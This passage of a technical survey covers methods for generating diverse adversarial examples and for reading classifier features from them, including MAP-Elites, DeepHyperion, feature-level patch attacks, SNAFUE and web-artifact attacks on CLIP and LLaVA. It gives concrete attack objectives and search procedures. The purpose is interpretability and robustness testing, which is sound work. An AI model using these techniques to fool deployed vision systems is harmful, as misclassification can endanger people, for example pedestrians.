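Restarting an attack from random points does not guarantee variety, because two very different faint patterns can exploit the same feature. The PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues ended at points far apart, but only the pixels were compared. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) compared random starting points by the logits they produced. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between two sets of logits was only 0.38.

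### Varied starting points and targets

Tashiro and colleagues choose starting points that differ in their effect on the classifier:

1. Give each class a random weight between −1 and 1.
2. Take two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits.
3. Start PGD from there, and draw new weights for the next restart.

Using random weights raised the average distance between starting points to 6.41, compared with 0.43 after two ordinary PGD steps. With 20 restarts and the same amount of computation, accuracy under attack fell from 46.06% with random restarts to 44.45% on CIFAR-10, and from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet, so random restarts had missed an attack on one or two images in every hundred. Tashiro and colleagues measured variety only at the starting points, though, and many of the finished attacks may still have exploited the same feature.

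Another option is to run a separate targeted attack for every wrong class, which gives nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Each attack then has a different target, but two attacks may still exploit the same feature if their target classes share it, and a single attack per class may miss some of that class's features.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) built images from scratch with an evolutionary search, which alters images at random and keeps those that the classifier labels most confidently. They targeted AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and searched for all 1,000 classes at once. Most of the images were unrecognisable to people, so they have no correct label and aren't strictly adversarial examples. But many contained something typical of the class. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water,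 and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white.

In one run, the images for three kinds of lizard looked alike. Another run produced a different type of image for the same three classes, so the network had more than one feature for them. Many images also repeated one element many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence often fell a little, which suggests that its confidence depended more on the number of parts than on how they fit together.

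### Training a network to produce many attacks

In 2017, two groups trained networks that could make an attack in one pass, without a new optimisation each time. Baluja and Fischer's Adversarial Transformation Networks turned each image into one altered version of it. Mopuri and colleagues wanted a whole range of universal attacks. Their generator turns ten random numbers into a pattern the size of a photograph, which changes no colour value by more than 10. For each photograph, training minimises

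$$L = -\ln(1 - q) - \lambda\, d$$

Here $q$ is the classifier's confidence, after the attack, in its original answer. The distance $d$ compares the classifier's outputs when two different patterns are added to the same photograph. Without this second term, the generator could learn to produce the same effective pattern for every random input. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much variety counts relative to success.

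To measure variety, Mopuri and colleagues counted how many labels made up 95% of the classifier's answers on 50,000 attacked photographs. On one network the count was 257, against 173 for the universal attacks of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with about the same success rate. On a ResNet-50, they trained three generators with different weights:

| Weight on variety ($\lambda$) | Answers changed | Labels making up 95% of answers |
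|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

Increasing the variety lowered the success rate somewhat. Because $d$ compares the classifier's confidences, the training almost directly rewards patterns that draw different answers from the classifier. The count of 348 labels shows that the training worked, but it doesn't measure how many features the patterns exploit.

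### The MAP-Elites algorithm

Quality-diversity search takes a different approach: a person first defines the kinds of input that matter, and the search then looks for the best example of each kind. The MAP-Elites algorithm of Mouret and Clune does this with a grid. Applied to a digit classifier, it works as follows:

1. Choose a score, such as how close the classifier comes to an error.
2. Choose one or more descriptive axes, such as how bold a digit is and how far it leans.
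3. Divide each axis into intervals, so that the axes together form a grid of cells.
4. Make some initial inputs, measure them, and place each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the highest score.
5. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly altered copy of its occupant. This is the mutation.
6. Measure the copy's score and its position on each axis.
7. If its cell is empty, or the occupant has a lower score, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
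8. Repeat from step 5 until time runs out.

Each input competes only with others in its own cell, so a very successful attack on thin digits can't displace a mediocre one on thick digits. The random choice in step 5 also stops the search from concentrating on the classifier's weakest point. A copy can land in a different cell from its parent, so a better attack found in one cell can help fill others.

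A cell may be empty because no input can have those properties or because the search failed to find one, as Mouret and Clune point out. Similarly, even if the classifier correctly classifies the input in a cell, a longer search might have found one there that it misclassifies.

The grid seems to help. *Diverse Prompts* (2025) compared MAP-Elites with random search on prompts for language models, a task that involves no attacks. MAP-Elites covered more than 60% of the grid with good prompts in 21 of 28 runs, and random search did so in 6. Nguyen and colleagues had used an early version of MAP-Elites with one cell for each class. Having one cell per class ensures variety between classes but not within one, so they needed separate runs to find the second type of lizard image.

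### DeepHyperion

In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) used MAP-Elites to map the errors of a digit classifier with 99.8% test accuracy. Three of them first looked at 30 handwritten digits and agreed to rate four properties: boldness, smoothness, discontinuity (gaps in the stroke) and rotation. They then rated another 600 digits and looked for a formula for each property that matched their ratings.

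The number of light pixels correlated with boldness at 0.67, and the total length of the gaps correlated with discontinuity at 0.90. The slope of a line fitted through the digit correlated with rotation at 0.43. The best formula for smoothness had a correlation of only 0.05, and the raters had often disagreed about smoothness, so the researchers dropped that axis.

Their program stores each digit as a set of curves and mutates it by moving the curves' control points, which keeps the result looking like handwriting. The score is the classifier's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other. The search favors lower scores, and a negative score means the classifier misidentified the digit. They ran the search 30 times on each pair of axes, for an hour each time, starting from 900 images of the digit 5. They divided each axis into up to 25 intervals.

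Zohdinasab and colleagues used several measures:

- Failing cells are those that contain at least one misclassified input, and filled cells are those that contain any input.
- Coverage sparseness measures how widely the filled cells spread. For each filled cell, they take the distance to the farthest other filled cell, counted in steps along the grid, and then average these distances. They also calculate the same figure for failing cells alone.
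- Misbehaviour probability is the share of all the inputs generated for a cell that the classifier got wrong.

For a set $F$ of filled cells with distances $d(i,j)$, coverage sparseness is

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F}\,\max_{j \in F}\, d(i,j)$$

This number can be misleading unless it is read alongside the number of filled cells. On a 25-by-25 grid, two filled cells in opposite corners score 48, the maximum, while a full grid scores only about 36.5.

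DeepHyperion found more than 100 failing cells for every pair of axes. It filled more cells, and found more failing ones, than two older tools, DLFuzz and DeepJanus. DLFuzz alters pixels, while DeepJanus moves the same curves as DeepHyperion but looks for pairs of similar inputs with different outcomes. With rotation and boldness as axes, DeepHyperion found over 250 more failing cells than the next best tool. Part of this advantage arose because only DeepHyperion searched for inputs to fill these grids. But it also found more errors in total, between 1,163 and 7,292 per run depending on the axes, compared with 43 for DeepJanus and 111 for DLFuzz.

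### From a map to a statement about the classifier

From the maps, Zohdinasab and colleagues concluded, for example, that thin, left-leaning digits are very likely to cause an error. They highlighted a cell only if its misbehaviour probability was above 80% and the lower end of its Wilson confidence interval was above 65%. The second condition excludes cells with too few inputs. If a cell has only one input and it fails, the misbehaviour probability is 100%, but the interval starts at 21% at the usual 95% level. A cell needs at least eight inputs to qualify, even if all of them fail.

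However, the interval assumes independent inputs, and many inputs in a cell may be slightly altered copies of the same digit. The search also favours difficult inputs, so 80% is not the error rate on thin, left-leaning 5s that people actually write. Some of the counted errors may not be mistakes. The classifier often misread bold 5s when part of the stroke closed into a circle, and a person might also read some of those as a 6 or a 9.

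An invented example shows how the pattern across cells supports a statement. A prober divides images of the digit 5 into 20 cells, with five degrees of lean and four of thickness. Method A makes 100 attacks, all in the two cells for thin digits that lean left or far left, and 90 succeed. Method B makes ten attacks in each of 12 cells, and 48 of the 120 succeed, or 40%:

| Successes out of 10 (invented) | Far left | Left | Upright | Right |
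|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Thick | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Method A is better for proving that the classifier has a serious weakness, but its results fit a classifier that fails on all thin digits, on all left-leaning digits, or on nearly every 5. Method B's results rule out all three, because most attacks using thick, left-leaning digits failed, as did more than half of those using thin, upright ones. These failures suggest that the classifier needs a thicker stroke to recognise a 5 that leans far left than one that stands upright.

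Ten attacks per cell are enough to detect only large differences. The 95% interval for 9 successes out of 10 runs from 60% to 98%, and for 1 out of 10 from 2% to 40%, so those two cells clearly differ. The interval for 4 out of 10 runs from 17% to 69% and overlaps with both.

The statement also depends on what the axis measures. If the prober measures thickness by counting light pixels, as DeepHyperion does, a small digit will count as thin. To find out which property matters, the prober can thicken the strokes of the misread digits without changing their size or lean, and separately enlarge the original digits without changing their stroke width. If only thickening restores the right answer, the classifier depends on stroke width.

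### Comparing measures of variety

Researchers use four main measures, and each can give a high score to a set of attacks that teaches little.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct wrong labels | How many wrong answers the attacks produce | One change can produce many labels, and several features can lead to the same one |
| Embedding distance | How far apart the attacks are in a model's internal representation | The distance has no name, and depends on the model |
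| Cells covered | How many cells contain an attack | The count depends on the axes and the size of the cells |
| Categories covered | How many types of failure a person finds | The count depends on the list of types and on who does the sorting |

Embedding distance is the easiest measure of variety to automate. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) makes attacks with an image generator and uses the variance of the images' embeddings in a ResNet trained on ImageNet. *GuidedRay* (2026) uses the average cosine similarity between pairs of attack directions, where a lower value means less repetition.

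Sets of attacks with different structures can have nearly the same average distance between pairs. If 100 attacks form two tight clusters of 50, and the clusters are 1 apart, the average is about 0.51. A set of 100 attacks that all lie 0.5 from each other has almost the same average, although the first set contains only two kinds of attack.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) studied robots that navigate by following instructions. It sorted 100 failures found by its own method and 100 found by the best existing method into eight types. The failures from its own method covered all eight types, while those from the existing method included no looping or errors in the order of events. The samples are small for this comparison, since a type that makes up 2% of failures has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. The researchers who built the method also drew up the list of types.

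All four measures can give nonsense a high score, because random inputs are very varied, so it makes sense to count only attacks that succeed and keep their correct label. Weissl and colleagues ask people whether each generated image still shows the original class, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* excludes attacks that are too short or too long, or that begin with a refusal.

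Success and variety also need separate figures. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained a model to write questions that other models get wrong, and rewarded it for both success and variety. Its best version caused errors 50.73% of the time with a diversity score of 85.41, compared with 39.89% and 61.78 for the best earlier method. A different method can therefore improve both figures, despite the trade-off seen in NAG. The study also reports both figures by skill, since a few easy skills can produce a good average.

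### Fixed axes or learned ones

The main choice in building a map is whether to fix the axes in advance. Fixed axes make the results readable, because every cell already has a description such as "thin and far left". But they hide patterns in features that have no axis. If sharp corners caused many errors, DeepHyperion's maps would scatter those errors over cells for boldness, gaps and rotation, because smoothness is not an axis.

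Zohdinasab and colleagues had a version of this problem when they tested a self-driving car in a simulator. With the number of turns and the sharpness of the sharpest turn as axes, they found about 143 failures per run but no region where failure was very likely. Clear regions appeared when they used the car's average position in the lane and how much its steering varied. Those axes are easier to connect with failure partly because they nearly measure it, since a car that drives close to the edge of its lane is already close to leaving it. An axis for the classifier's confidence would have the same defect, because it would predict errors well but give very little information about the input.

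Adding more axes quickly becomes impractical. With 25 intervals per axis, two axes give 625 cells, three give 15,625 and five give almost 10 million. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, list this among the weaknesses of a fixed grid, along with its trouble with properties that have no upper limit or can't occur in some combinations. They propose a form of local competition that doesn't need a grid.

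Each axis also needs a reliable measurement. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) used two models that can read images, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-VL, instead of formulas to rate each picture's style and level of detail. The ratings were too inconsistent to guide the search. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better.

*TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) uses an algorithm to find the regions instead. The method computes an embedding of each input and groups similar inputs into clusters, which form a map. It repeats this with different embeddings and clustering methods to produce more maps. It then trains a network to tell the clusters apart and keeps the map whose most similar pair of clusters is easiest to separate. The method only sorts existing inputs, so it has the same limit as a test set.

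On handwritten digits, the learned map had about as many regions per digit as DeepHyperion's but grouped the digits differently. The similarity between the two groupings was 0.605, where 1 would mean that every region of one map fell inside a single region of the other. De Vita and colleagues compared how well each map located inputs that exposed faults they had introduced into the classifier's training. In the regions they selected, 96% of the inputs on the learned map helped expose the fault, against 88% on DeepHyperion's. But when they tested how well the maps separated misclassified digits from the rest on six classifiers, each map did better on three.

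People could often understand the learned clusters for digits. De Vita and colleagues showed participants examples from two clusters and asked them to sort new images between the two. The pairs of clusters that were hard for the network to tell apart were usually hard for people too (correlation 0.74). About 65% of participants said they had used boldness and 58% orientation, two of the properties that DeepHyperion's raters had chosen. On CIFAR-10 photographs the correlation was 0.35 and not statistically significant, so the learned clusters may rest on properties that people don't notice. Someone probing the classifier who finds many errors in such a cluster still has to work out what its images have in common.

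A map with fixed axes can still show signs that an axis is missing. If a cell contains many inputs and the classifier gets about half of them wrong, the outcome depends on something other than the cell's description. The prober can first divide the cell more finely, in case the boundary between right and wrong answers runs through it. If the smaller cells are just as mixed, comparing the inputs the classifier got wrong with those it got right may show which property to measure next.

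## Reading features from image attacks and testing them with natural objects

Even with a varied set of attacks, someone has to look at them, notice what they have in common and infer which feature the classifier is responding to. This is easy to get wrong, because people see patterns in almost any set of pictures, and an attack may work through something they can't see. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, proposed checking the inference with natural objects. If the attacks seem to work by adding coloured circles, then pasting a photograph of something with coloured circles into a new picture should cause the same mistake.

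The researchers tried this with attacks that made a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. They pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee because the attacks contained coloured circles. The network had classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence, and it classified the new one as a fly with 97% confidence.

### Attacks made with an image generator

PGD changes pixels directly, and nothing in its objective discourages noise. Casper and colleagues instead used BigGAN, an image generator whose layers turn a list of random numbers, called a latent, into something that looks like an ImageNet photograph. They changed the numbers that pass between two layers, which tends to alter shapes, colours and textures. The result is a feature-level attack, meaning one whose change people can see and describe.

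They tested three main ways of getting such a change into a picture:

- A patch attack generates a small square image and pastes it into a photograph. The patch covers a sixteenth of the picture.
- A region attack starts from a generated picture and replaces one block of the generator's internal numbers, so the change blends into its surroundings.
- A generalised patch attack makes a region attack, cuts out the part of the picture that changed most, whatever its shape, and pastes that into other pictures.

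Patch attacks generally worked best. To make one, an optimiser searches for the change $\delta$ to the generator's numbers that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $A$ builds the attacked image from a photograph $x$, a random transformation $t$ such as a blur or rotation, and a random position $l$ for the patch. $C$ is the classifier, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss for the target class $y_{\text{targ}}$, which is small when the classifier gives that class a high probability. Because the formula averages over photographs, transformations and positions, the patch can't depend on one particular arrangement of pixels. $L_{\text{reg}}$ controls how the patch looks. In the basic version it contains only the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so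 penalises fine-grained noise.

### Keeping the patch from looking like the target

The easiest way to make a classifier answer "fly" may be to draw a fly. An attack like that reveals very little, and the answer may not even be a mistake. Casper and colleagues therefore added three terms that disguise the patch as something else. With $a$ for the attacked image and $p$ for the patch cut out of it and enlarged, the full expression is

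$$L_{\text{reg}}(a) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(a) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{logistic}}[D(p)] + \lambda_3 H[C'(p)] - \lambda_4 L[C'(p),\,y_{\text{targ}}]$$

Each $\lambda$ sets the weight of its term. The terms work as follows:

- $\mathrm{TV}(a)$ is the total variation.
- $D$ is BigGAN's discriminator, a network trained to tell generated images from real photographs. Its term is large when the patch looks fake.
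- $H$ is the entropy of the confidences that a second classifier, $C'$, gives the patch on its own. It is 0 when all the confidence falls on one class and about 6.9 when it is spread evenly over 1,000 classes, so minimising it makes the patch look like some particular thing.
- The final term is the second classifier's loss for the target class, which grows as its confidence in "fly" falls. The formula subtracts this loss, so the optimiser prefers a patch that doesn't look like a fly.

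The optimisation determines the disguise, which can be any class that works. For $C'$, Casper and colleagues used adversarially trained networks because these made the patches easier to interpret. This is consistent with other evidence that attacks on such networks tend to contain recognisable objects.

The disguises were good but imperfect. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane, and the network classified it as a crane at full size. But the crane had some of a pufferfish's colouring and pattern, which may have become more prominent when the patch was small.

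To test how well the patches worked as attacks, Casper and colleagues made 250 disguised patches with each of seven versions of the method and pasted each patch into 100 photographs. Patches optimised pixel by pixel, without a generator, raised the classifier's confidence in the target class least. As a control, the researchers pasted in shrunken ordinary photographs of the target class. The classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%, so a small picture of the target object usually has almost no effect on the classifier.

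They also made another 100 disguised patches, printed the ten best and photographed each next to nine objects, including a backpack and a banana. The average confidence in the target class was 31%, more than half of what the same patches had achieved digitally, though it varied widely between photographs. A patch that still works when printed, lit and photographed is unlikely to depend on exact pixel values, but it could depend on a pattern that people overlook.

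### From several patches to a rule

The procedure for reading a feature and testing it has these steps:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as bee and fly.
2. Make several attacks that work on any photograph of the source class.
3. Look for a motif that recurs in them and resembles a natural object.
4. State it as a rule, such as "bee plus traffic light gives fly".
5. Paste photographs of that object into photographs of the source class.
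6. Record how the classifier's confidences change.

For step 2, Casper and colleagues used the basic attacks, without the disguise terms. The person doing step 3 therefore has to ignore anything that merely looks like the target class.

Step 5 addresses the possibility that a generated patch shows coloured circles but fools the classifier only through a faint pattern it also contains. Nobody optimised the photograph of the traffic light against the classifier, so it is very unlikely to contain the same pattern. If the photograph causes the predicted error, something visible in the patches probably affects the classifier.

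Two choices make the published examples look stronger than an average case. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches for each rule, and they showed only the six photographs, out of 50, on which the pasted object raised the target confidence most. The averages printed with the examples cover only those six. If one irrelevant photograph in ten happened to cause the error, someone who tried ten would have a 65% chance of finding at least one that worked. The examples therefore show that the predicted mistake can happen, but not how often, and Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept.

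The rule may also be based on the wrong property. A traffic light has red and green lamps, a dark casing and a strong vertical outline, and it covers part of the picture. To find out which of these the classifier responds to, a prober could paste in a black-and-white traffic light, a few coloured balls, and a plain grey rectangle of the same size. If the balls have the same effect as the original traffic light and the other two don't, "coloured circles" is the better description.

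This procedure has the advantage that its attacks depend on the source class. Casper and colleagues compared it with class impressions, which are images optimised to look as much as possible like one class to the network. Class impressions of flies contained little that resembled a traffic light. In another case, attacks suggested that adding a blue object would make the classifier label an Indian elephant as African, and pasting one into the image had that effect. Class impressions of the two elephants showed no difference in blueness. A picture of what the network associates with African elephants in general may reveal little about how it separates them from a very similar class.

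The attacks also showed two simpler associations that class impressions could have revealed too. The network linked barber-pole stripes with barbershops, which is reasonable, and a particular type of skin with bikinis, which could cause harm.

### SNAFUE

Looking through patches by hand takes time and limits the search to objects that somebody thinks of. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the step from generated patch to natural object. Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), relies on the classifier's own embedding to decide which natural images resemble the generated patches. They applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet:

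1. Train 30 generated patches to turn any photograph of the source class into the target class, and keep the ten that work best.
2. Run the ten patches through the classifier and record the embedding of each from the layer just before the logits.
3. Do the same for 265,457 natural images, which come mainly from collections of photographs of objects, scenes and surfaces.
4. Adjust the embeddings of the generated patches so that the more successful patches count for more, and so do the entries on which the patches agree.
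5. Compute the cosine similarity between every natural image and every generated patch.
6. Keep the 300 natural images most similar to any of the patches. Leave out any image for which the target class is among the classifier's top ten answers.
7. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the target confidence most.

The weight in step 4 depends on how much an entry varies across the ten patches, relative to its average. An entry with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, and an entry whose standard deviation exceeds its mean gets a weight of 0.

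The embeddings make the search practical because step 7 takes only 15,000 tests for each pair of classes, while pasting all 265,457 images into 50 photographs would take over 13 million. The embeddings of the natural images can also be reused for every pair. Training the generated patches takes most of the time.

Casper and colleagues first tested whether SNAFUE could rediscover the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that they knew of, three from each of three earlier papers. SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for all nine pairs of classes. Most of the time, the patches showed features similar to those that people had identified, but SNAFUE also found some new features.

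They then ran two larger searches. The first paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. The second paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related classes, because clothing often appears with people and a car that misclassifies a pedestrian could kill someone. A patch's success rate is the share of photographs that the classifier assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigns to that class without the patch.

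| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

For 963 of the 5,000 pairs of similar classes, the best patch had a success rate of at least 50%. The criterion in the last row of the table is much easier to meet. It requires only one error in 500 trials per pair (ten patches on 50 photographs each), and the network already distinguished the similar classes poorly.

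### Why similar classes are easier

The difference between 6.9% and 0.1% affects how to read a rule like "bee plus traffic light gives fly". A simpler mechanism could produce the same result even if the network had learned nothing special about bees in combination with traffic lights.

A feature can have the same effect on two pictures but change the network's answer only for the one that was already close to the decision boundary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traffic light adds 2 to the logit for "fly" in any picture. If a photograph of a bee has a logit of 5 for "bee" and 4 for "fly", the traffic light raises "fly" to 6 and the answer changes to "fly". A photograph of a wallet with a logit of 9 for "wallet" and 0 for "fly" is still classified as a wallet, because "fly" rises only to 2. The bee in the published example started at 55% confidence, so the network was already unsure.

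To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher can paste the traffic light into many kinds of photograph and compare how much the logit for "fly" changes, instead of comparing the final answers. If the change is about the same in every kind of photograph, the network treats a traffic light as weak evidence for a fly whatever else is in the image. If the change is large only in photographs of bees, the effect depends on the combination of bee and traffic light.

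Generated patches usually succeeded on more than half of the clothing photographs, so some attacks do work on these pairs. Casper and colleagues say the result could reflect a limit of SNAFUE or of natural patches in general. An optimiser can build a patch that raises the classifier's score for "fire engine" more than any ordinary object would.

### What the control comparison means

For comparison, Casper and colleagues repeated the experiment on similar classes with patches cut from the centre of photographs of the target class, screened in the same proportion. Of these patches, 10.4% had a success rate of at least 50%, against 6.9% of SNAFUE's patches.

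The control patches succeeded more often than SNAFUE's and required no search for hidden weaknesses, but they show the target itself. If someone pastes part of a fly onto a bee and the classifier labels the image "fly", the label is arguably correct. SNAFUE excludes images that the classifier would recognise as the target, and the remaining images still succeeded about two-thirds as often as the control patches. We learn more about the network when a picture of a cat makes it classify an envelope as a carton than when a picture of a carton does.

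The 10.4% is also much higher than the average confidence of 0.24% that photographs of the target class produced in the 2021 experiments. Those experiments used random target classes, no screening and smaller patches, which covered 6% of the picture compared with about 15% for SNAFUE. The figures therefore do not conflict, but they show how much the outcome depends on the set-up.

The first of three open questions about the 6.9% is how much the embeddings contributed. Answering it would require screening 300 randomly chosen natural images as a control, with the same exclusions and on the same photographs. Some of these would work by luck, and only the original successes beyond that number would be due to the search.

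It is also unclear how well the patches would work on new photographs, because Casper and colleagues chose and scored them on the same 50. A patch that works 40% of the time has about a 10% chance of working on at least 25 of 50 photographs, and screening favours patches that did well by chance. The true share is therefore probably somewhat lower than 6.9%.

Finally, a patch that covers 15% of a picture may hide the part that identifies the source class. Hiding a bee's stripes could be enough to make the classifier label it a fly, whatever the patch shows. The control with target-class patches has the same problem, so comparing the two does not remove it.

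### Reading the patches afterwards

In the 2021 procedure, a person states a rule and then tests it with a photograph. SNAFUE instead finds ten natural images that work as attacks, and a person then describes what they have in common, so the description itself is untested.

SNAFUE selects natural images whose embeddings resemble that of a generated patch, so a selected image could share a hidden pattern with the patch as well as a visible object. If all ten selected images show cats, a prober can collect new photographs of cats without consulting the classifier and paste those in instead. If the attack still works, that would support "cat" as a description of what fools the classifier, beyond those ten images.

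Sometimes no description suggests itself. Casper and colleagues give three examples of results that people couldn't read or that told them little:

- For damselflies classified as dragonflies, the ten patches had no obvious common feature.
- For redbones classified as vizslas, two breeds of dog, several patches shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and any of these might have been responsible.
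- For hippopotamuses classified as Indian elephants, the patches showed African elephants. They had passed the exclusion rule because the target was a different species, but they reveal only that the two elephants look alike to the network.

For the dogs, new patches such as a brown dog on a grey background and a lawn with no animal could distinguish between the candidates.

Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the description. A captioning model, BLIP, described each of the ten images, and ChatGPT summarised the captions. This worked for sets of cats and children. But where people saw black and white birds, the summary mentioned only birds. It left out the colours, which probably mattered because the target class was "killer whale". Someone who relied on the summary would wrongly expect a red parrot to work. Both models are from 2022 or earlier, and current ones would probably do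 much better.

SNAFUE can also generate patches that are near-copies of each other. Generating 64 patches instead of 4 made little difference to how well the final natural patches worked. Using fewer saves time, but Casper and colleagues point out that the generated patches may be redundant and miss other weaknesses. More varied patches might lead to different natural objects. SNAFUE also can't find an object missing from its image collection.

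### Faults from the data and faults of the representation

Once a prober has a rule that holds, they can ask where the fault came from. Casper and colleagues distinguish between faults that come from the training data and faults in the representation the network happened to learn.

Cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, presumably because people often photograph cats in cardboard boxes. Young children made it classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle, presumably because children ride tricycles. In both cases, the network learned a pattern that holds in its training photographs but doesn't define the class. Learning the same pattern would also help a different network classify those photographs.

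Other findings are harder to explain by what appears together in photographs. Black and white birds pushed the answer towards "killer whale", parallel lines towards "spatula", and red or orange cars towards "fiddler crab". Cars seldom appear with fiddler crabs. The network seems to confuse different things because they share a colour or pattern.

Casper and colleagues assigned these causes by judgement and did not test them. A researcher could count how many training photographs of cartons contain a cat, then remove those photographs and retrain. If cats no longer make the network favour "carton", the data caused the fault. For the crabs, the researcher could retrain on the same data from new starting weights. If the fault disappears, it was specific to the first network's representation, but if it persists, its cause is still unclear, because networks trained on the same data can learn the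 same arrangement of features.

The remedy depends on the kind of fault. Training the classifier on new photographs of cartons without cats should help with the first kind. There is no obvious set of photographs to add for the second, although a prober can train the classifier on the pasted images with their correct labels.

### Newer generators can still hide the cause

BigGAN dates from 2018, and diffusion models now make far more convincing pictures. They start from noise and remove it in many small steps. An attacker can adjust each step slightly to raise a classifier's confidence in the wrong class.

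Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, found that nudging a generator in this way often fails to produce a visible feature. Pictures made with and without the nudges were almost identical, so the nudges had only added a small, hidden perturbation to a realistic picture. Someone studying such a picture might attribute the classifier's response to the background or the lighting, when the cause was as invisible as in a PGD attack.

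Collins and colleagues made two changes that helped the attacks transfer to other classifiers. They averaged the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture, which weakens perturbations that depend on exact pixels. They also steered the generator partly towards a description naming both classes, such as "banana and burger", so that visible parts of the wrong class appeared. Of the pictures made to fool a ResNet-50 with randomly chosen targets, 60.1% also fooled an Inception-v3, compared with 35.0% for plain steering. For ViT-H, a large vision transformer, the figures were 36.8% and 25.8%.

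The improvement suggests that visible features of the wrong class affect different networks in similar ways. But if a picture contains parts of both a burger and a banana, "banana" is not clearly wrong. Patches cut from the target class have the same problem. Odd-looking pictures may also cause some of the errors. The comparison without an attack used ordinary photographs, not generated ones, and Collins and colleagues report that visual defects inflated the success of their targeted attacks made on ViT-H.

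Entrants in a 2024 competition also built on the BigGAN approach. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes one team that retrained the generator itself and another that used a diffusion model to turn a rough patch into a clearer picture. The competition scored the teams' methods on planted faults, as Casper and colleagues had done in an earlier comparison that included SNAFUE.

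### Pasted objects on vision-language models

Many current classifiers, such as CLIP, do not have a fixed last layer for their classes. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and captions from the web to give a picture and its description similar embeddings. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its embedding with those of short texts such as "a photo of a dog".

In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) pasted real logos, symbols and snippets of text into photographs to mislead the models CLIP, SigLIP and LLaVA. They collected 87,000 such items from a large set of web images and searched for those that most often produced a chosen wrong answer. The tasks included judging a person's age and the country where a photograph was taken. They did not need to generate patches or use the models' gradients, and they estimated each item's effect from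 only ten photographs per class.

Their test also fixes two weaknesses of SNAFUE. For each photograph, they covered the spot where the item would go and kept the photograph only if the model still classified it correctly, so an error after pasting can't come simply from hiding something important. They also measured success on photographs they had not used in the search.

With these controls, success rates reached 90%, and items found on one model often worked on others. Text was the most effective. The misspelling "senors" and the word "Retirement" pushed the answer towards "senior", although Qraitem and colleagues had removed text that exactly matched a class name. Brown logos pushed it towards "brown hair", and red and white designs towards "Japan". Whether each of these is a fault depends on the task. A brown logo is not evidence that someone has brown hair, but Japanese lettering in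 a photograph is often good evidence that it comes from Japan.

*DASH* (2025) is closer to SNAFUE in design but searches for whole photographs instead of objects to paste. It generates images that make a vision-language model report an object that isn't there, such as a dining table. It then uses these images to search ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for real photographs that cause the same error. It groups the photographs into clusters of similar images. Each cluster suggests a rule about what causes the error, and testers don't have to put together an unlikely combination of objects.

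### Testing a rule on newly generated pictures

Researchers can also generate test images from written descriptions. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) first worked out which words best described what each neuron contributes to CLIP's output. They then looked for neurons that help separate two classes and picked words that those neurons link to the wrong class. A language model wrote scenes combining these words with the correct class, and an image generator drew them.

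CLIP mistook the dog for a deer in about 23 of every 100 pictures made to cause that error. For the other four pairs of classes, the figure was between 5 and 8. When Gandelsman and colleagues took the words from randomly chosen neurons instead, it was about 1 or lower for every pair. The rules therefore contained information about CLIP, though CLIP still classified most of the pictures correctly, even with only two classes to choose from.

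Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated the whole cycle with an AI agent. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, generates and edits images, observes a model's scores and proposes a rule. A separate copy of Claude then writes prompts for two sets of new pictures, all showing the object in question. The set with the supposed feature should score high and the set without it low. If the two sets' scores don't differ enough, the agent revises its rule and tries again, usually stopping after two to four rounds.

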